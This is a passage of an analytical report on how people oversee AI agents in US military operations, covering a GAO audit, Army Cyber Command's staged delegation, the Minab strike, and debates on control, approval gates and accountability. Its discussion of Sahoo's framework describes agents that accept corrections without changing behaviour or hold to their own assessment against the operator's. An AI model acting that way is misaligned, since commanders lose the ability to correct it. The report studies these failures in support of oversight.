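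Adding ten planted errors to the shift would take 24 minutes at 2.4 minutes each. After ten shifts, the headquarters would have 100 results. If officers caught 60 of the 100 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 50 to 70 per cent. That estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones, so testers should copy real mistakes instead of inventing obvious ones. The software must also stop any planted recommendation that an officer approves from becoming an order.

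Testers can also check whether officers notice missing information. They could remove an important report from the agent's summary and see whether the officer asks for it. A colleague would be ready to supply the report before anyone acts.

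## Audits and records of use in operational commands

Experiments show how well people check AI recommendations in a test, but not whether operational commands make such checks. That evidence has to come from auditors, investigators and the commands' own records. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how ten military AI projects apply the Pentagon's guidelines. The review covers preparations for oversight, such as monitoring plans, more than oversight itself. Most of what the public knows about the commands comes from officials describing their own programmes.

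### The GAO's survey of ten projects

ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* traces the review to a provision in the Senate's report on the 2025 defence authorisation bill. The auditors surveyed ten of the department's components, which include its services and agencies, about ten selected projects. The department is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to a National Public Radio (NPR) report carried by KJZZ. The ten selected projects include tools that identify battlefield targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Neither account specifies how many projects use agents, so the findings are about military AI in general.

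Six of the ten officials who answered said their teams had identified risks in using the project "in an operational environment". This is probably the least worrying of the critical answers, because a team that has found a risk can reduce it or warn users. The other four teams may have a safe system, an unfinished one, or one whose risks nobody has looked for.

Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets of responsible AI. The contractor and the testers both work from the requirements, which set out in writing what a system must do. If the requirements for an agent that ranks boats don't include a log of rejected rankings, the contractor has no duty to build one. Adding it after the system is in service usually costs more.

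Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some may have expected to hand the tool over to another organisation and let it decide. But the builders know best what a monitor should record, and they have to include the means of recording it before the handover.

Most of the officials reported at least initial steps towards following the tenets, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. The press accounts do not show how far the groups of six, four and three overlap, so anywhere from zero to three projects could have a known operational risk, unsuitable requirements and no clear plan for monitoring. A project with all three problems would be much more worrying than one with a single gap.

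### The six tenets

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the tenets in a memorandum in May 2021. They describe the work an organisation has to do to get AI with the qualities listed in the department's AI Ethical Principles of 2020, such as being traceable and reliable. In June 2022 the Department of Defense (2022) turned the tenets into a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which assigns each task to a named office. The examples in the table apply the tenets to the hypothetical agent advising on the strait.

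| Tenet | What it calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Clear oversight at each level and a way for users to report concerns | A watch officer knows whom to tell when the agent ranks a ferry as a threat |
| Warfighter trust | Training, testing and monitoring, so that operators know how far to rely on a system | The officer can see how often the agent has been wrong in similar traffic |
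| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Risk management from design onwards | The contractor repeats the tests after changing the model |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI as part of what a system must do | The agent has to display the age and source of each report |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with industry, universities and allies | An allied staff can learn the agent's known weaknesses |
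| AI workforce | Recruitment and training of people with the right skills | The headquarters has someone who can interpret the agent's logs |

The answers about requirements relate to the fourth tenet, and those about monitoring relate to the second, which calls for "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback". Together, these would give an officer much of what the experiments suggest a good reviewer needs.

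The tenets, however, do not define what counts as meeting them. "Initial steps" towards governance could mean that a project has appointed a responsible official or that it already has a working system for reporting faults. ExecutiveGov also reports that components interpreted the guidance unevenly, so two officials who gave the same answer may have applied different standards.

### What ten projects show about 300

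Ten answers are enough to show that a problem exists, but give only a rough idea of how common it is. If the GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of projects whose officials were unsure about monitoring (three of the ten) would be about 7 to 65 per cent, or roughly 20 to 195 of 300 projects. For the share with unaligned requirements (four of the ten), it would be about 12 to 74 per cent.

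A random sample of ten could still show that these problems are not very rare. If only 5 per cent of all projects had uncertain monitoring, the chance of finding three or more such projects in the sample would be about 1 per cent.

The GAO selected the projects, though, and the accounts do not describe a random selection. If auditors chose prominent projects, these may have received more attention than most, so the average project could be in a worse state. Some of the gaps may close before anyone uses the systems if many of the chosen projects were at an early stage. Officials were also describing their own work, which gave them a reason to present it favourably, though several gave unflattering answers.

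A random sample of about 75 of the 300 projects would estimate each share to within about ten percentage points. Inspecting a few of them in person would also help, since an auditor learns more from seeing last week's monitoring log than from asking whether monitoring is planned.

### Vacant posts and a council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Division of the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, is meant to help projects follow the tenets. As of February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan remained incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the department adopted the plan. This count gives a small task, such as appointing a contact person, the same weight as building a testing framework, so the 35 completed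 efforts may represent more or less than half of the work.

Three people each working 1,800 hours a year could spend 18 hours on each of 300 projects if they did no other work. Ten people could spend 60. The division's job is to write guidance and train others, so it does not need to inspect every project. But officials told the GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them, and three people can provide only limited access.

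The division also runs the Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to exchange methods and solve shared problems. The council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials told the auditors they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components said closer collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that time. Six of the ten surveyed said sharing tools and lessons would help them apply the tenets.

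Hegseth has an argument for fewer such bodies. In a January speech, he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. A council that meets rarely and has unclear powers can delay a project, but the four components had trouble while the council was not meeting at all. The GAO believes responsible practices help the department adopt AI faster, which is plausible where each project would otherwise have to work out the same guidance alone.

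The auditors recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter, with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both, though agreeing to address staffing needs does not commit it to hiring seven more people. It had carried out neither recommendation by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out. There is more reason to doubt that it will because its own 2022 plan already called for a council charter and a fully staffed office. CDAO officials also told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring under the research and engineering directorate.

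Older recommendations also remain open. GAO (2022) asked the department to define who does what when its organisations collaborate on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce, which makes it hard to know how many qualified supervisors it has. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on both.

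Some members of Congress share the concern. At a hearing in May 2025, Republican Representative Don Bacon complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In a letter of 21 September 2026, Democratic Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons worried that agencies were putting adoption ahead of governance.

### Agent Network's promises

Agent Network matters more to operations than most of the department's agent projects. The CDAO announced it on 25 June 2026 and leads it with the commands that run American operations in the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. MeriTalk reports that it will start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The department wants to offer agents through a common network so that units don't each build their own.

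Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said that the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) likewise describes people as keeping authority over targeting decisions, while MeriTalk's account has them in "supervisory roles". The two descriptions are compatible if a person must approve each strike but only monitors the steps before it. Where a targeting decision begins remains undefined. For example, sending a drone to look at a building again can be the step that puts it on a target list, even though it may seem like routine surveillance.

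The promise of options "within seconds" refers only to the time agents take to produce them, not the time staff need to check them. A command that reported much faster decisions overall would have to show that the time saved did not come from less checking.

The department promised that Agent Network would undergo operational evaluation. The accounts by MeriTalk and Edwards do not name an evaluator, a pass mark or a date for publishing results. The trial proposed for the DASH 3 claim would also suit Agent Network, with timing starting at the first intelligence report.

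A common network could make such an evaluation easier. If an agent makes a particular serious error once in 500 recommendations, a unit that receives 100 a month would see it about once every five months and might dismiss it as a fluke. Thirty such units on one network would together see it about six times a month, enough for someone to notice a pattern, but only if the units report errors to a shared record. Without that record, the network would spread the faulty agent to 30 units while each still saw the error only rarely.

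### How Army Cyber Command decides what to review

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the commander of Army Cyber Command, described its supervision of agents in more detail at an Army conference on 12 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). The command runs, defends and attacks computer networks for the Army. Its work on agents began in April under Task Force Lexington, with a handful of jobs such as data engineering. The command has since mapped out a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles including analytic support and network analysis.

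For each task, the task force asks whether the agent can do it alone or a person should still check it. Staff watch how the agents perform, retrain them where necessary and gradually give them more freedom. Eubank said that these decisions are made "daily and weekly" and that, for now, all work has a human in the loop.

This is a sensible way to introduce agents, since trust depends on performance at a particular task. An agent that summarises logs well may be bad at deciding which computer to disconnect. However, Eubank did not give a threshold for releasing a task from review, which matters because a few good weeks can make an unreliable agent look safe. Earlier good results are also weaker evidence once an agent has been retrained.

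Eubank's description of the checks also leaves it a little unclear whether people approve agents' actions before they take effect. He said that every machine team checks in daily with its human team, which reviews the work. A daily check is enough for a report that nobody has sent yet. But if an agent changes a firewall setting at 9 a.m. and a person reviews it at 5 p.m., the network has already run on the new setting for eight hours. His statement that all work has a human in the loop is true in the strict sense only if people also approve such actions beforehand.

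The same command sponsors ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for agents that attack enemy networks. The programme's nonprofit partner writes that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Help Net Security reports that it is not known whether a working tool exists.

The Army also plans to give defensive agents more freedom through Project Griffin. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said at the same event that the Army had received more than 100 submissions, narrowed them to ten and chosen two companies, whose awards it expected to announce on 16 October. The first awards are for agents that respond to an attack either within limits set by a human operator or together with one. The case for letting agents act before a human approves is fairly strong, because an intruder can copy files while an officer is still reading the alert, and disconnecting one office computer for an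 hour is easy to undo. It is much riskier to disconnect a server that a hospital or an air base depends on, so the limits need to reflect what each machine does.

### Continuing to check after release

When the command stops reviewing a task, it also loses its main source of information about the agent's errors. It could keep some of that information by checking a random sample. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks a week with an error rate of 1 per cent. Staff check 50 of them, recognise every error they see, and raise an alarm if they find three or more.

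If the error rate stays at 1 per cent, the sample triggers a false alarm about once every 70 weeks. If a software change raises the rate to 5 per cent, the sample has a 46 per cent chance of triggering an alarm each week, so the staff would take a little over two weeks on average to notice. In two weeks, the agent would make around 100 errors instead of the usual 20. That delay may be acceptable for sorting routine alerts but probably not for disconnecting machines, so the command should check more of the disconnections or keep the approval gate.

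The sample should be random even if staff also choose some tasks to check. People tend to pick tasks that look difficult, which helps them find errors but makes their picks a poor basis for estimating the total number of errors.

### Maven and the operations in Iran

The Maven Smart System is older than the agent projects. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect objects in drone footage. It now combines many kinds of data for staff who plan operations and choose targets. Soldier Systems (2026) reports that the department's Super Intelligence Office supports the system. The office's name reflects the Trump administration's decision to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents.

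Maven combines ordinary software with AI, so its use by a headquarters in an operation is weak evidence of how much AI influenced that operation. One officer might use Maven as a map to plot a target that analysts found by hand. Another might use Maven to select an object that a computer-vision program detected and accept a suggested way of striking it.

The Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June supports the claim that the military used AI in the 2026 war in Iran, but not that AI chose any particular target. It states that Anthropic provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, "including for use in Iran operations", but does not mention Maven or describe what the tools did. A language model on a classified network might have translated intercepted messages, summarised intelligence or compared possible targets, and these uses carry very different risks.

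To establish Maven's part in a strike, an investigator would need the target's record from when it first appeared in the system. The record should identify whether a person or a program first proposed the target, which data the proposal relied on, and what changed before approval. It should also preserve the version of the software in use at the time, because later versions may produce a different result from the same data.

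### The strike on the school in Minab

A strike during the war hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had announced an investigation a few weeks before it revised its targeting doctrine in April. Bloomberg did not report any findings on why the strike hit the school, and it did not link AI to the strike.

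Nothing in that account justifies assuming that AI was involved. The use of AI tools somewhere in the Iran operations does not connect them to one particular strike, and attacks have hit the wrong buildings for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Investigators would first need to compare where the attackers aimed with where the weapon hit. If a weapon aimed at the base missed, the cause was probably the weapon or its guidance. If it hit where it was aimed, they would have to find out why someone had approved that target. An outdated database might have listed the school as part of the base, an analyst might have misread an image, or the planners might have known about the school and misjudged the danger to it. Software could have contributed to some of these errors, but people could also have made them without it. The remedy would depend on the cause, since retraining a model does not correct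 an outdated database.

The revised doctrine contains new material on reducing civilian harm, but this is not evidence about the cause either, because Bloomberg found it unclear whether the material reflects lessons from the war. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the revision to a process that had taken several years.

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help prevent targeting errors. An automatic check could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps, and a person could review anything unexpected. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 proposed targets, five of which are schools or clinics listed by mistake. If the check flags four of the five, along with 5 per cent of the other targets, analysts have about 54 flags to review. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 18 hours of staff time and could prevent four strikes on schools or clinics.

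The fifth building would still be on the list, perhaps because the public map was out of date. An officer might also show automation bias by taking the lack of a flag as proof that the building was safe to attack. The check is therefore a valuable addition to the existing verification, but it would be dangerous to use it as a replacement. These figures are invented, and without the investigation's findings we cannot know whether such a check would have made a difference in Minab.

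### What the public accounts leave out

The accounts of Agent Network, Army Cyber Command and the Iran operations describe people reviewing AI output, but do not report how many recommendations the reviewers rejected, how long they spent or how many errors they missed. These figures need to come from the same set of recommendations, because each can mislead without the others.

Measuring an agent's accuracy also requires records of the recommendations that officers rejected. Suppose an agent proposes 100 targets and officers reject 20 of them. Forces attack the other 80, and investigators later find that four were wrong, an apparent error rate of 5 per cent. If ten of the rejected proposals were also wrong, the agent's real error rate was 14 per cent. The officers caught ten of the 14 errors, but they also turned down ten good proposals. A headquarters that kept no record of rejections would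 see only the 5 per cent rate, and might decide that its officers' checks were no longer necessary.

If a command publishes only its average review time, its reviews can look more thorough than most of them were. For example, if officers approve 90 recommendations in ten seconds each and spend ten minutes on each of another ten, the average is 69 seconds. This may be fine if the officers chose the right ten to examine closely. To find out, the command has to record how long each review took, how risky the recommendation was, and whether it proved to be correct.

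Software can measure review time automatically, but it records only how long a page was open, and a reviewer may have left it open during a meeting without checking anything. A reviewer who opened three of the original reports probably did check something.

Error rates are the hardest figures to obtain, especially in war. After a strike, investigators may be unable to enter the area and confirm what the building contained. Forces are also more likely to investigate a strike that causes a public outcry than one that destroys an empty warehouse. A command could reduce this bias by having analysts review a random sample of past recommendations, including rejected ones, using everything learned since. The analysts would have to record some cases as unresolved, because counting those as correct would make the agent look more accurate than the evidence supports.

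The department has already planned some of the necessary record-keeping. Its 2022 strategy directed the components to report at least once a year on exemplary uses of AI, including failure modes and ways to reduce risk, and the CDAO to keep these reports in a central repository. It also called for ways for users to report concerns. Press accounts of the GAO's audit do not identify which of these efforts are among the 29 incomplete ones. Reports on exemplary uses could also miss the most instructive failures if those come from projects that nobody would put forward as examples.

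In a 2026 review of 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, the GAO recommended that each agency require its officials to collect lessons learned systematically, and the agencies agreed. If one command found that a supplier's agent kept no usable log, for example, the next buyer could demand one before signing.

Commanders have good reason to keep some of this information secret, because an enemy who knew that an agent often mistook fishing boats for patrol boats could exploit the error. Total numbers of recommendations, rejections and confirmed errors would be much less useful to an enemy, particularly if the department published them a year late and combined the figures for several commands. The details could go to the congressional defence committees and to GAO auditors with security clearances, as other sensitive information does. The GAO already works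 this way. Its 2022 report on the department's AI planning was the public version of a sensitive report it had issued that February.

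## Arguments over whether agents can be supervised and who answers for them

Better records would show how often supervisors miss an agent's errors, but people who accept those figures could still disagree about involving agents in lethal decisions. Some writers would keep certain agents out of those decisions. Others would measure human control while the agent works, or block its actions until a person approves them. A company that sells agents argues that people will have to approve less and monitor more. All of them have to explain who is responsible when a person approves a bad recommendation.

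### The case against some agents in lethal operations

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that some agents built on language models are unfit for lethal use even if a person makes the final decision. She means agents that combine battlefield data or manage a battle, not agents that write reports. In simplified form, her argument is:

1. Armed forces may use AI in the kill chain only if human judgement is a main part of the explanation for why they struck one target and not another.
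2. Much of that explanation lies in the data: which reports someone collected, believed and passed on.
3. When a language-model agent collects and combines the data, the agent makes those choices.
4. Armed forces therefore cannot justifiably use such agents for this work in lethal operations.

Davidovic gives the example of a commander who tells an agent there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent might pick a truck because three cameras caught a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing. Nobody told it to look for blue or decided that three cameras were enough. It also decides when to send another sensor and when to ask a person. Because it remembers earlier missions, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. The observer can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

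She describes this as a transfer of authority. Epistemic authority, in her sense, is the right and duty to form the beliefs that matter, and an agent takes it over when it decides which camera to trust. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices with moral and legal weight, and an agent takes over some of it if it decides, without asking anyone, that it has enough evidence to recommend a target.

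Davidovic argues that an agent's filtering of information can be the main reason for a strike even when a person approves it. She compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the accused owns the right type of gun and that someone similar was near the crime, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the innocent person faces trial mainly because of what the officer left out. She also does not think people could monitor the agent's filtering as it happens, because there is too much of it. They would need another AI tool, which would also have to interpret the data.

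Davidovic's argument is weakest where it moves from "the agent filters the data" to "human judgement no longer explains the result". Commanders have always worked from filtered data. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes the British air defence system of 1940, in which women in an underground room merged radar reports into one picture and headquarters sent up fighters based on it. Human judgement explained those decisions because people did the filtering, so Davidovic's case depends on what is lost when software replaces them. One loss is that investigators can no longer question the person who filtered the reports or hold that person to account. But an agent that overlooked fewer schools than a tired staff would be safer. Davidovic lists safety and responsibility as separate reasons for wanting human judgement, and such an agent could improve safety while weakening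 responsibility.

If analysts build their own case for each target from the original reports before looking at the agent's, much of the result again depends on their judgement, but the agent saves them little time.

Davidovic rejects a ban as unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting these agents. She recommends better testing, some fixed rules that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement can be from the outcome. However, she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got in using such agents for data fusion. If few headquarters depend on them yet, restricting them would be easier now than later.

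### Measuring control while the agent works

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo argues that human control should be treated as a matter of degree, not as something a system either has or lacks. The argument assumes that control rises and falls during an operation, that each way of losing control has measurable effects, and that software outside the agent can restrict the agent when the measurements get worse. Sahoo concludes that armed forces can manage a loss of control and often restore control without ending the mission, though the framework can't guarantee this.

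Sahoo identifies six failures and gives each a safeguard and a measure.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Main safeguard | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent acts on a meaning the operator did not intend | Test orders in normal and manipulated conditions | 1 minus the average distance between intended and actual meaning |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does | Certify before use that corrections work | Actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change |
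| Belief resistance | The agent sticks to its own assessment against the operator's | Show confidence and sources; require the agent to defer | Largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small steps add up to something nobody can undo | Irreversibility budget | Share of the budget left |
| State divergence | The operator's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Regular summaries that the operator confirms | Time since the last confirmed summary |
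| Cascade severance | One faulty agent sets off defensive reactions in others | Report odd behaviour to a person; isolate faulty agents | Share of agents that respond and behave coherently |

The system converts each measure to a number *n* from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

Above 0.8 the mission continues as normal, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander checks more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4 they may only protect themselves, and a person has to authorise each action. Below 0.2 they switch to a preset safe behaviour.

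In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones are monitoring a river crossing when an opponent feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander orders them to disregard it. One agent acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away, so its correction ratio is 0.4. Dividing this by the target ratio of 0.6 gives *n*₂ = 0.67. The six numbers are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.00. The score is 0.58, the lowest of these, so the software limits all the drones to reversible actions.

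The overall score for the same behaviour depends heavily on the target. At the start of the mission, Sahoo converts a ratio of 0.92 into a score of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. If the target stayed at 1 throughout, the disobedient agent would have *n*₂ = 0.40 and the overall score would fall to 0.40, the border of the range where a person must authorise each action.

Taking the minimum also hides how many things are going wrong. Sahoo claims that the score captured the combined effect of false beliefs and ignored corrections, but it would still have been 0.58 if every correction had worked perfectly. The score also recovers oddly, rising to 0.86 by the end although only 0.71 of the irreversibility budget was left twelve minutes earlier. Sahoo's rules let a commander top up the budget, but this improves the score without undoing anything the drones did.

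Better definitions could fix these problems. A harder problem is that agents score better on some of the measures when they agree with the operator, who may be wrong. Suppose an agent is almost certain that a boat is a fishing boat, while the operator is almost certain that it is a patrol boat. Even if the agent is right, Sahoo's measure of belief resistance would make it look poorly controlled. A high score for control is evidence that an agent obeys, which a commander needs, but not that the target is lawful.

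The measurements also take up the operator's attention. To use invented figures, an officer who had to state a confidence level for 30 assessments every 15 minutes, at ten seconds each, would spend a third of their time doing so. Sahoo accepts that the workload needs study and that nobody has calibrated the measures. An enemy could also feed the system strange data to lower the score and make the software restrict agents that are working well. Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds and keeping them secret.

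Parts of the framework would be useful even without a reliable overall score. For instance, a headquarters could send an agent small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders and check whether it follows them. This test would require no theory of control and could reveal an agent's resistance to correction before it receives an important order.

### Approval gates and restricted access in a Brazilian design

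*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), from Brazil's aeronautics institute, ITA, describes a system with a simpler form of control for the country's navy, army and air force. A coordinating agent splits each request into parts and passes them to specialised agents, each with access to a limited set of data and tools. Any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems must pass an approval gate.

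The design assumes that an agent does serious harm only when its output takes effect, that software can reliably prevent this until a person approves the output, and that the person will have enough evidence to judge it. If these assumptions hold, agents can safely gather data and propose options while people keep the decisions with the greatest impact.

An agent's permissions depend on the type of work. In administration, it could query non-sensitive data fairly freely but could only produce reports and analyses. In strategic work, it could read high-level intelligence and draft scenarios, leaving decisions to general officers and the defence ministry. In operational work, it could propose courses of action for the operational commander to approve. In tactical work, it might see live data from one ship or aircraft but could only issue alerts and suggestions.

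The gate would be a strong safeguard against an agent that tries to act by itself, and access limits would reduce the damage from an attack. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on groups of agents without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time. Their design would therefore check the identity of partner agents, trace every command to an authorised person, and keep untrusted data from changing an agent's behaviour.

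The assumption about evidence is the weak one. Braga and colleagues want each recommendation to include a trail back to its sources. The trail helps an officer check what the agent used, but it doesn't show what the agent ignored, and Davidovic's objection centres on that omission. Limits on the agent's access to data can make the problem worse. If the agent assessing boats in a strait has no access to the fishing register, it can't find out that a suspicious boat is licensed to catch tuna, and the approving officer may assume that it checked.

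The division between types of work is also imperfect, because administrative work can affect operations indirectly. If an administrative report understates a shortage of spare parts, a commander may send out an unsafe aircraft.

The design is a concept without a prototype. Braga and colleagues suggest testing one in a simulated joint exercise and measuring the burden of oversight by how often people override the agent and how long approval takes. Both measures would be low for an officer who approves everything in five seconds, so the exercise should also include planted errors and count how many the officer catches.

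### Speed, rivals and the move to monitoring

The argument for replacing approval with monitoring comes largely from Scale AI, which sells agents to the US military and is developing the Thunderforge planning project. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) disclose that two of them are Scale AI executives with a commercial interest. The company published its longer white paper in January 2026, and its agentic warfare page advertises its agent software. In a later draft, it urged NATO to invest in the same kind of system. The argument could still be right, but these commercial interests are a good reason to look for evidence from someone who doesn't profit from it.

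The white paper's premises are that some attacks already happen too fast for people to approve each response, that adversaries are building forces that decide faster, and that the slower side will lose. It concludes that, for more of their work, commanders will have to move from approving each action ("in the loop") to setting goals and limits and intervening when needed ("on the loop").

Air defence supports the premise about speed. If 1,000 drones arrive over five minutes, an officer who approves each shot has on average 0.3 seconds per drone. The white paper also notes that systems such as Patriot and Phalanx already engage incoming threats faster than a chain of command could.

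In planning, by contrast, most of the delay comes before approval. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, complain that war plans take two years to write. If agents cut that to a week and the commander then took three days to decide whether to approve the plan, the process would still be almost 99 per cent shorter. Tadross and Jonker also call a commander who manually reviews "every data packet" a "fatal bottleneck", but a commander can stop reading raw data and still approve each strike.

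Part of the disagreement is about terminology. In one passage, the white paper describes being on the loop as receiving "higher-level courses of action" to decide on. By the usual definition, a commander who must choose one before the system acts is still in the loop. Other passages go further and describe future systems that act alone for long periods when an enemy jams communications.

The evidence about China is mixed. The white paper counts 81 Chinese government projects, not all of them military, that used language models in the first half of 2024, but it also says that many Chinese military systems are immature. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer claim that moving first will be "overwhelmingly decisive", while the white paper calls AI a cautionary tale about the limits of the advantage of moving first, since Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones. Even if China does move quickly,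 copying its speed would help only if the faster decisions are good.

The best evidence in the white paper supports delegating slowly. In 2020 a Pentagon office tested image-recognition software that watched for intruders. The software matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but did much worse at dawn and dusk. The office recommended halving the number of guards when the software worked well, and using full staffing or even turning the software off when it didn't. A commander could apply this method to agents, one task and one set of conditions at a time.

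Scale AI's own recommendation is close to this. In its white paper, the company proposes giving agents more freedom where effects are urgent, tightly bounded or largely reversible. It expects people to keep deciding on individual targets, urban operations and actions that could escalate a war, "even at some cost in tempo". INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, similarly recommends shifting authority between people and machines according to speed, uncertainty and the risk of escalation. The decisions Scale AI would leave to people cover much of what worries Davidovic, although she would object that agents could still choose the data behind an individual target.

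### Following one wrong recommendation

To see who could answer for an error, suppose the agent advising on the strait labels a fishing boat as a patrol boat, an officer approves the recommendation, and a missile sinks the boat. A harbour record showed that fishing boats used the same port as the navy, but the agent ranked it too low to include. The company that built the agent had bought the agent's language model from another supplier.

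| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done | Records that would help prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | General weaknesses, such as worse answers under a deadline | Warn buyers and announce changes to the model | Test results, version history, notices to buyers |
| Agent's builder | The agent tends to drop reports of civilian traffic | Display omitted reports; retest after each model change | Test logs, design decisions, the contract's requirements |
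| Approving officer | The port was shared, if the screen or a quick search showed it | Ask for more evidence or refuse | What the screen displayed, what the officer opened, the time available |
| Commander | Officers had two minutes per case; staff had reported earlier errors | Allow more time or require a second source | Orders about speed, staffing lists, error reports |
| State | Testing was thin and supervisors lacked training | Pay for tests, review legality, delay the agent's use | Approval papers, legal reviews, audits |

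Dates matter as much as the documents themselves, because responsibility for the same mislabelled boat depends on who knew of the agent's fault beforehand and what they did about it. Suppose the builder's tests showed that the agent dropped reports of civilian traffic in 12 of 200 runs. If the builder told nobody, it carries much of the responsibility. If it warned the headquarters and the commander still allowed only two minutes per case, much of that responsibility moves to the commander. If the commander passed on the warning and the officer had an hour, the officer has more to explain.

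One party's responsibility also doesn't have to reduce another's. The builder's silence does not excuse a commander who ignored earlier errors, and both can be seriously at fault.

The model supplier is usually the party least directly involved in the strike. It may be unable to see how a classified system uses its model, and if the customer refused the contract limits it proposed, it can fairly say that it didn't control the use. It could still have disclosed what it knew about the model. A supplier that replaced the model a month before the strike could bear more responsibility, especially if it described a major change as routine.

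The most useful record would be a list of the reports the agent retrieved but left out. Without it, investigators can't tell whether the officer missed available evidence or never had a chance to see it. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, since Scale AI's own white paper warns that a convincing rationale can hide an error or manipulation. Sahoo's proposal to tag every belief with its sources would help investigators find other recommendations that relied on the same bad data.

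According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australia's defence policy requires an Accountable Officer to be named in advance for each function that uses AI, and forbids transferring accountability to a technology. The organisation must also document every delegation of authority. These rules are easy to follow for one agent with one task, but harder if that agent starts several others and one of them exceeds its authority, which *Law at the Speed of AI* classes as a broken chain of command.

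### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when an autonomous system causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. The more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine itself responsible. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

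An agent that advises differs from Sparrow's aircraft because people set its goals and a person approves the strike. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem for a while, but he expects the demand for speed to eventually end that approval. Scale AI's argument for monitoring is an example of that demand.

Others reply that the chain of command already establishes who is responsible. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders have some control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. For example, a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it mislabels one boat in a hundred has chosen to take that risk. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military hierarchy makes it possible to assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

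These replies are convincing about moral responsibility, but criminal law is narrower. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who fails to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes can be guilty of them. An agent cannot form criminal intent, so there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) adds the problem of whether the commander knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders who knew or "should have known" about the crimes. In the *Blaškić* case, however, the appeals court for the former Yugoslavia applied a stricter test under its own statute. It required information that put the commander on notice of offences, and held that knowing of just any risk was not enough. An agent working at machine speed may give the commander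 no such information before the harm occurs.

Command responsibility therefore closes less of the gap than its defenders suggest. But the gap is also smaller than it first appears, because criminal law doesn't punish every honest mistake by human staff either. If a careful analyst had misread the harbour record, probably nobody would have gone to prison. The new problem is that when an agent makes an error that would count as reckless in a person, nobody answers for it.

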